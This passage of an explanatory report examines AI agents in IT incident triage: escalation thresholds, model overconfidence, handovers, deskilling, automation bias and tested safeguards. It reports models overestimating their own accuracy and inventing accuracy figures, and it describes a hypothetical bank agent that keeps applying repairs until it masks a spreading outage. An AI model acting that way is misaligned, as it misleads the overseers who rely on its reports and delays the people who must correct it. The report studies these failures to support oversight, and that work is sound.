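| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
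| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100 per cent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were all correct. None of the thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers did not tell the models what errors or escalations cost. But if a missed major incident costs 40 times as much as an escalation, as in the earlier priority example, the correct threshold is 97.5 per cent, and the first six models would act alone too often.

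A model's size did not predict how readily it escalated incidents. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A vendor that replaces its model could therefore change which incidents reach a person, even if the IT department has not changed its settings.

The models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. The researchers measured how often each model escalated when the prompt did not state its accuracy, then found the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. They treated that figure as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was higher than the true accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Average estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent across models, while average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent.

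Averages can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80 per cent on average, close to the actual 78 per cent, but it underestimated itself by 38 percentage points in one loan condition and overestimated itself by 27 points in one Wikipedia condition.

Overconfidence is harmful because it lowers the threshold that the AI agent applies in practice. With a threshold of 97.5 per cent, an AI agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points acts on answers that have only an 88 per cent chance of being right. If the possible error is a missed major incident, acting on such an answer takes an expected 24 staff-hours (0.12 × 200), compared with 5 for escalating.

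### What improved the models' decisions

For two models, the researchers added a sentence saying that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. The correct threshold was then 75 per cent. They also let the models reason at greater length before answering. The table gives the share of decisions to act or escalate that were correct:

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
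| Accuracy statistic only | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| With costs | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| With more reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| With both | 87.1% | 78.8% |

With more reasoning alone, Qwen predicted more accurately but also escalated less, so it did no better overall. The combination helped both models considerably, although GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Afterwards it made almost no mistakes, even on the film data, which the training had left out. But it had not learned to judge how likely it was to be right. When the prompt left out the accuracy, the model usually made up a figure between 75 and 85 per cent, and its decisions at a cost ratio of four were then right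 only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

An AI agent at a service desk would have the same problem. The department can tell it that password resets have solved 95 per cent of similar complaints, but that figure comes from normal operation and is badly wrong during a login outage. Fixes for a new kind of fault have no past success rate.

None of the tasks involved incident handling. Each had two possible answers and a fixed penalty for every error, whereas an AI agent handling an incident can choose among many actions, some of which are hard to undo. The models tested are no longer the newest, and since size did not predict caution, the results are a weak guide to how a newer model would behave. The study is a good reason to measure how a particular AI agent escalates incidents, but its percentages are not estimates of how often such tools miss major incidents.

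The models in that study decided only after finishing a prediction. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies an AI agent that can hand over partway through a task. His rule also allows for mistakes by whoever takes over. If q is the probability that they succeed, and the cost of computing is small enough to ignore, the AI agent should escalate when

p < q − C_escalate ÷ C_error

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the person's recorded decision as the right answer, which in effect sets q to 1. Shaikh shows mathematically that the extra loss from imperfect handovers depends on how well calibrated p is, and he considers confident mistakes the main danger. His first test with real models supported two of his three predictions, but it used a small coding model that handed over to a larger one, not to a person.

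He also assumes that q does not depend on how the first attempt went. This is reasonable for a draft, which the stronger model can throw away, but less so for a live system that the AI agent has already changed.

### Taking over halfway

In a hypothetical incident, the bank's AI agent is allowed to reset passwords and restart software without approval. The login service is failing intermittently, so some of these repairs seem to work. The agent doesn't call the engineer on duty until 09:40, when its confidence drops below its threshold.

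| What the AI agent has done | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|
| Closed six tickets after the cashiers managed to sign in once | Eight open tickets instead of fourteen |
| Reset the passwords of all fourteen callers | Some sign-ins fail because computers have saved the old passwords |
| Restarted one of two login servers at 09:05 | Errors fell at 09:05 and then rose again, so the fault seems to have begun after the restart |

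Each of these repairs is reasonable for a single ticket, but together they hide some of the evidence of how widespread the fault is, add a second cause of failed sign-ins and make it harder to see when the fault began. The engineer has to work out which symptoms come from the original fault and which from the repairs.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the source of the title of Reed's talk, explains why joining late is such a handicap. Someone who controls an industrial process by hand keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. This picture takes time to build, so operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system must act on minimal information or spend time catching up. At the bank, half an hour of catching up would add 40 per cent to the 75-minute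 repair.

The engineer also has to find out where the AI agent recorded its actions. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, cites Dekker and Woods on how automation creates new tasks for people, such as finding out where to look to see what the automation is doing. Bainbridge argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

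People also hand over late to one another. The bank's desktop analyst restarted the first cashier's computer before returning the ticket, and a busy analyst might not have written this down. An AI agent can record every command with the exact time, so it may leave the next person better informed than a colleague would. Palcuie's good experience with AI summaries at shift changes is consistent with this. However, the record only covers what the agent did and observed, so if it never looked at the other branches, the engineer will not find them in its notes.

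The fault may disable the AI agent too. If the bank's AI agent signs in to other systems through the failing login service, it could lose access to them at 08:50 and hand over everything at once, just as calls are increasing. Palcuie's team at Anthropic already has to plan for this, because they can't use Claude to repair Claude when it goes down.

### Why skills might fade

An engineer who takes over in these conditions needs more skill than usual, but may have had less practice. Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it by applying it and seeing the results. Automation removes the opportunity to do either. She also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. An IT department that introduces an AI agent today also has staff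 who learned the work by hand, so the long-term effect may be hard to judge from the first few years.

Observing the AI agent is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. This is a serious problem for Thoughtworks' newest arrangement, in which people mainly observe.

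In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings about automation still apply and that AI adds new problems, partly because it takes over cognitive tasks and people struggle to see its limits. Endsley is a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, best known for her work on situational awareness, according to the Norwegian regulator Havtil.

InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* applies the argument to IT. It reports on a discussion between people from Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly, which centred on the "Leftover Principle", the idea that as automation takes over routine faults, people are left with the unusual and difficult ones. They have less practice but remain responsible for decisions they may no longer have the expertise to make confidently. According to a summary of a report by The Register, Palcuie also warned that relying too much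 on AI could weaken engineers' skills.

Responders will not necessarily handle fewer incidents, though. InfoQ describes the number of incidents as the number of software changes multiplied by the chance that each one causes a failure. If AI coding tools triple the number of changes and halve the failure rate, incidents rise by half. Responders would then handle 40 per cent fewer incidents than before if an AI agent resolved 60 per cent without human help (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6), but 5 per cent more if it resolved 30 per cent (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

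The tickets that an AI agent passes on to staff may also be better practice for recognising major incidents. At the desk with 10,000 tickets a month, 20 of them major, an agent might close 8,000 and pass on 2,000, including 16 of the major ones. Major tickets would then make up 0.8 per cent of the work that people see, instead of 0.2 per cent. Staff might become more alert as a result, but they would also see fewer ordinary password complaints and might lose their sense of how many to expect on a normal morning.

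### What studies of automation have found

Nash studied the role of automation in incidents using the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software failures. A search for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing" found 459 reports, and manual coding narrowed these to 189. She recorded whether automation had detected the incident, contributed to it, hindered the repair or been part of the solution, and whether people had to intervene. People had to intervene in 75 per cent of cases, or about 142 of the 189.

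This figure does not mean that automation fails three times out of four, because companies rarely publish reports about faults that software repaired before anyone noticed. Nash also chose the subject because she thought people were presenting automation as a cure-all, according to QCon San Francisco (2024), where she gave the talk. The study predates most AI agents and did not measure anyone's skill, but it shows that people were still essential in many of the failures that companies chose to report.

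The best-known measurement of skill loss after the introduction of AI comes from medicine, where AI software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. A 2025 Polish study examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without this software, some before AI became part of their routine and some after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

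That is a drop of about a fifth, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a reason for further research and says such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

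A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
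|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients where needed.

The trial does not rule out a smaller loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies used different measures and counted different growths, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they leave it uncertain whether routine use of AI weakens this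 skill.

Neither result transfers easily to IT. The endoscopists still performed every procedure themselves, and the software only drew their attention to parts of the image. An engineer gets no practice from a ticket that an AI agent closes, so the loss of skill could be greater. However, coordinating an outage also takes skills that an AI agent may not affect, such as deciding whom to call and getting several teams to agree on a plan.

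Nash, Palcuie and the discussion InfoQ reports all support the idea that people are still needed, but none provides measurements of incident responders' skills before and after an AI agent took over routine work. Their evidence makes skill loss among responders plausible but does not establish it.

If the prediction is right, the effect could reinforce itself. With an escalation cost of 5 staff-hours and an error cost of 200, Shaikh's threshold is 92.5 per cent when engineers solve 95 per cent of the incidents they receive. If their success rate falls to 80 per cent, the threshold falls to 77.5 per cent. An AI agent that minimised costs would then escalate fewer incidents, giving the engineers even less practice.

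### Drills instead of routine cases

Drills could replace the lost practice. Pilots train for engine failures that few of them will ever experience, and IT departments can likewise simulate outages. InfoQ recommends simulations, tabletop exercises and deliberately causing faults in a controlled setting. With monthly drills, analysts can practice handling a fourteen-ticket outage far more often than most would meet one in routine work.

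Bainbridge's first, simpler suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. A service desk could do this by sending a random share of ordinary tickets to people. Some staff may welcome the chance, since Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Drills cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. Drills may also leave out things that staff learn from routine tickets, such as how the bank's cashiers usually describe a fault and which branches rarely call.

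Drills can take much less staff time than an AI agent saves. An agent that closes 8,000 tickets a month, each of which would have taken staff six minutes, saves 800 staff-hours. Four hours of drills a month for each of 20 analysts would use 80 of those hours. But if the department has already cut its staff by the full 800 hours, nobody will be free to attend. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

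## Safeguards and how to test them

Besides training staff for incidents that a tool mishandles, a department can adopt six triage rules that could make a wrong or missing suggestion less likely to delay a declaration. Researchers have tested two of them in experiments, mostly outside IT: making people decide before they see the tool's answer, and letting the tool abstain. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the other four at a service desk, so the case for those depends on indirect evidence and arithmetic.

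### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

A ticket form can hide the tool's proposed priority until the agent has entered one. The agent then sees the proposal and may change the entry. This is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias, because the agent first has to judge the priority from the caller's account alone.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Participants worked without the AI, saw its advice and explanation immediately, or used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs. These made them decide before seeing the advice, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

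| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though participants still did much worse than without AI. The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the result is not specific to deciding first. Participants found these designs more complex. The more they liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

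*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared seeing the AI's opinion first with answering first. Seventy doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group, so it probably made few errors that answering first could have helped doctors avoid.

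Deciding first added 57 seconds to an average case of about ten and a half minutes, but this difference could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raised it to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. All six were in the group that had to answer first, which suggests that busy staff may skip the step. If tickets took the same 9 to 15 per cent longer, a desk that spends six minutes on each of 10,000 tickets a month would need another 90 to 150 staff-hours a month.

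The doctors' answers also seemed to influence GPT-4's analysis, even though it was instructed to work independently. A service desk tool should therefore assign a priority before it receives the agent's.

Other studies support showing the machine's answer later. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people's estimates moved 51 per cent of the way from an anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the background facts, and 68 per cent when they saw it afterwards. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed readers most when they came first. Summaries shown after the reviews often did not change readers' opinions. This is a reason to have agents read a ticket before its summary.

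Agents who decide before seeing the tool's suggestion can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate and then moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's. At that rate, an agent at the bank who estimated 40 affected users and then saw a proposed figure of 1 would settle on about 20. The AI influenced the pathologists more when they were under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

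Staff may also use the tool mainly to confirm what they already think. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists had more trust in AI triage recommendations that matched their own judgement, and accepted them more readily.

A service desk could limit the harm from the AI's proposed priorities by hiding them on a random tenth of tickets. This would protect only those tickets, but it would also show how well agents rank tickets without help.

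### Raising a priority but not lowering it

One safeguard is to let the tool raise a ticket's priority, for example from P3 to P1, but never lower it. A person can still lower the priority after reading the ticket. This rule guards against the kind of false reassurance that misled analysts in Bono's trial, but it also removes the benefit of correct reassurance.

Suppose that agents miss 25 per cent of the month's 20 major incidents and wrongly raise 0.5 per cent of ordinary tickets, while the tool misses 20 per cent and wrongly raises 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 5 per cent of major incidents (0.25 × 0.20). Letting either one raise an incident therefore reduces misses from five a month to one, but increases false alarms from about 50 to about 150.

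When the tool raises a ticket's priority, it should only prompt the duty manager to read the ticket. The extra 100 false alarms then take 10 staff-hours instead of 500.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because an agent and a model that both look at one ticket at a time will tend to miss the same incidents, those spread across several tickets. Staff may also take the absence of an alert from the tool as confirmation that a P3 rating is correct.

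### Counting tickets whatever the model predicts

A count of similar tickets can catch an incident whose reports are scattered, because it covers the whole queue. For example, when seven access complaints arrive from at least three branches within half an hour, the software alerts the duty manager, even if the model has ranked each one P3 with 99 per cent confidence.

The right number depends on the normal traffic. If complaints arrive independently at an average of λ per half hour, the probability of exactly k in one half hour is:

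P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

This is the Poisson distribution. For a desk that normally gets two access complaints per half hour and is open for 320 half hours a month, it gives these false alerts:

| Complaints needed | False alerts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 a month |
| 6 | 5 a month |
| 7 | 3 every two months |
| 8 | 1 every three months |

Real complaints bunch together, for instance on Monday mornings, so a desk should check the number against its own records. Requiring complaints from several branches would remove some of the false alerts.

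The count should not rely on the model's grouping. With a strict similarity threshold, the bank's tool split the fourteen tickets into groups of six, five and three, none of which reaches seven. A list of words such as "open", "password" and "connect" is cruder, but it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the model.

A ticket threshold higher than one will miss a major incident that produces a single ticket. Optus's five customer reports would not have reached a threshold of seven. For a few services, such as emergency calls, the threshold should be one.

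### Abstaining when key fields are blank

A tool that abstains leaves the priority empty and sends the ticket to a person when information about the affected service or the number of users is missing. This keeps staff from mistaking a guess for an assessment, but it takes up their time on the tickets that are hardest to rank.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention on 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients with breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI model gave a prediction for each. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the model withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions where the model was liable to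 be wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the model abstained, unnecessary treatments returned to normal, but clinicians missed as many treatments as when it gave wrong advice. They may have thought the abstention message meant that the model had found nothing, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether that difference was significant.

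A service desk should mark the priority field "not assessed, ask how many users are affected" instead of leaving it blank or filling in P3. The model in the experiment withheld every wrong prediction, which was possible because the researchers knew the right answers. A rule based on blank fields will still let through wrong predictions on complete tickets.

Experienced staff may be more receptive to an AI's advice if it sometimes abstains from giving any. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with AI help. For roughly half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted it 53 per cent of the time if the AI had previously abstained and 38 per cent if it had not.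 Among the others, acceptance was 68 per cent if the AI had abstained and 73 per cent if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so better advice cannot explain the difference between the groups.

### Declaring without penalty

Wright State University already lets any member of IT staff declare a major incident. A no-penalty rule adds a promise that nobody will be penalized for a mistaken declaration made in good faith. It addresses the personal consequences that may keep the bank's desktop analyst from declaring one.

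In the invented example, cutting that analyst's personal penalty for a false alarm from 15 points to 1 would lower the threshold for escalating a tool-assigned P3 from 86 to 29 per cent (1 ÷ 3.5). This is still far above the 2.4 per cent that suits the bank, so managers would also have to make the call quick and encourage staff to make it.

A nursing study provides some indirect support. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) recorded how worried nurses were about their patients over 31,159 patient-shifts and found that the worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. They suggest that models built on recorded data may miss information that nurses have. Similarly, an analyst who has heard a cashier mention another branch may have information that is missing from the incident data.

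The drawback is more false alarms. In the talk *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, incident manager Redick (2026) complains that chasing false positives wastes minutes during outages. By the bank's figures, though, about 40 unnecessary calls take up as much time as one missed major incident. A false alarm does more harm during a real outage, when it takes specialists away from the repair.

### Correcting priorities before retraining

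When staff link tickets to a major incident, software can give each ticket a second label, "part of a major incident", and keep the original priority in its own field. This keeps the desk's old mistakes from becoming the next model's training data. In the simple feedback model, correcting 80 per cent of misses instead of 25 per cent would cut the long-run miss rate from 40 to 12.5 per cent.

Misses that nobody has noticed are harder to correct. If six of a month's 10,000 tickets belong to unrecognised major incidents, reading 500 at random would take 50 staff-hours and find an average of 0.3 such tickets. Reviewers will find more by starting with bursts of similar tickets and with outages in the monitoring data.

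Corrected labels can also cause false alarms if the model classifies each ticket in isolation. If fourteen tickets reading "The application won't open" are labelled as part of a major incident, the model may flag every such complaint. Its input also needs to include the number of similar tickets open at the time.

### Running the tool silently

Before relying on a tool, a department can run it on live tickets for some months without showing staff its output. This allows a fair comparison between the tool's output and staff decisions, because the tool cannot influence those decisions. If the tool flags an outage that staff have missed, someone outside the service desk should be allowed to tell them.

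Tests should mainly measure recall on major incidents and time to declaration, not overall accuracy. The clock should start when users lose the service, or at the first ticket if nobody knows when that was. Major incidents that nobody declared must stay in the comparison as the slowest cases. Otherwise, a team that misses its most difficult incidents will appear faster than one that eventually declares them.

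Reviewers also have to look for major incidents that neither staff nor the tool caught, because leaving them out overstates the recall of both.

### What forty major incidents can show

Suppose the tool catches 36 of 40 major incidents in the silent run. Its observed recall is 90 per cent, but with so few incidents the true figure could be quite different. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval for a share p observed in n cases, with z = 1.96:

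(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Caught | 95% interval for recall | Time needed at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 1 month |
| 36 of 40 | 77% to 96% | 2 months |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 5 months |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 20 months |

A department with two major incidents a month would need 20 months to collect 40, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. Replaying old incidents adds cases faster, if the department kept the tickets as they looked on arrival.

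Comparing the tool with staff on the same incidents is more efficient, but 40 incidents may still be too few. For example, staff might catch 32, including 30 that the tool also catches, while the tool catches six that staff miss. Both miss the other two. Only the eight incidents on which they differ help show which is better. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29 per cent of the time.

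### Testing people and the tool together

A silent run cannot show how staff will react to the tool. Simulations of abstention usually assume that when the tool abstains, people decide as they would without AI, but Jabbour and colleagues found this assumption to be wrong. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) proposes testing staff and tool together through joint activity testing, the method used in the nursing experiment.

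Testers have people use the tool on a range of difficult cases, including some where its output is good, some where it is mediocre and some where it is poor. They report the results for each level of output quality separately instead of averaging them. AI Frontiers warns against simply patching whatever a test reveals, since no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. It favours helping staff recognise and recover from errors that nobody foresaw.

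An IT department could test this on a small scale with 24 analysts and eight simulated incidents. Each incident would have four versions, one with no tool and three in which the tool gives a correct, vague or wrong suggestion. Every analyst would handle all eight incidents, two in each version, and six analysts would see each version of each incident. The department would record whether each analyst declared a major incident and how long they took.

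According to Ohio State University, most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, so this size is realistic. It would produce 192 decisions, but they would cover only eight incidents, which limits what the department can conclude about other kinds of fault.

Drills work best when wrong suggestions follow a run of correct ones, because staff need time to start trusting the tool. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A department that tested only its most experienced analysts would underestimate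 how often wrong suggestions mislead its staff.

The researchers acknowledge that joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and that planning it takes expertise. The eight half-hour drills would take 96 staff-hours, less than half the cost of one missed major incident at this desk.

### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of a tool's suggestions that staff change. The same low rate can come from a good tool or from inattentive staff, as in these invented figures:

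| Per 1,000 suggestions | Good tool, attentive staff | Poor tool, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0 | 70 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 40 | 12 |

Planted errors are wrong suggestions that the department inserts on purpose, so it knows the right answer in advance. They separate the two cases, and they also give a rough estimate of the tool's real error rate:

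tool's error rate = override rate ÷ share of planted errors caught

For the inattentive staff, this gives 3 per cent ÷ 0.30, or 10 per cent. With only 40 planted errors, the interval runs from about 7 to 17 per cent. The formula assumes that staff never override a correct suggestion and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

The department should plant errors in drills or copies of closed tickets, so that no user waits because of a test. Staff should know that it plants errors, but not where, though knowing this may make them more careful than usual.

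Testers also need to count how often staff reject good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used a fictitious AI aid and measured harmful acceptance and harmful refusal separately. Both declined as clinicians gained experience. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A service desk that has agents decide before they see the AI result already has this record.

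Team-wide figures can hide individuals who have stopped paying attention. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracked how often each clinician left the tool's red alerts unresolved. The clinicians with the highest rates saw those rates rise towards the end of the trial, and the researchers suspected that they had disengaged.

### The fourteen tickets with the safeguards

Suppose the bank's fourteen tickets arrive at even intervals from 08:40 to 09:10, and that the first seven come from at least three branches.

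| Safeguard | Effect that morning |
|---|---|
| Ticket count | Alerts the duty manager at 08:54 |
| Abstention | Sends nine tickets to a person at the desk by 09:10 |
| Declaration without penalty | Makes the desktop analyst more likely to call at 11:30 |
| Deciding first | None, because agents and tool both choose P3 |
| Raising only | None, because the tool never proposes more than P3 |
| Correction before retraining | None until the next outage |

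The count is the first safeguard to detect the incident. If the duty manager needs ten minutes to read the seven tickets and phone two branches, the bank declares a major incident at 09:04 and restores the login service at 10:19. Without the safeguards, it declared one at 12:50 and restored the service at 14:05.

Abstention would probably have worked a little later, because one person would have seen nine similar complaints in the same queue. But that person might have ranked each one P3 and moved on. If the analyst had called at 11:30, the service would have been back at 12:45, five minutes after the P1 deadline.

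Deciding first could still have helped if the form had required agents to ask how many colleagues were affected. An agent who learned that nobody in the branch could sign in might have entered a higher priority, and under the raise-only rule the tool could not have lowered it.

The count depends on a word list that someone wrote before the outage. If the list had contained "connect" but not "open" or "password", the software would have counted three tickets and alerted nobody. The nine tickets without an affected service would then have been the bank's best chance of noticing the outage before ten o'clock.
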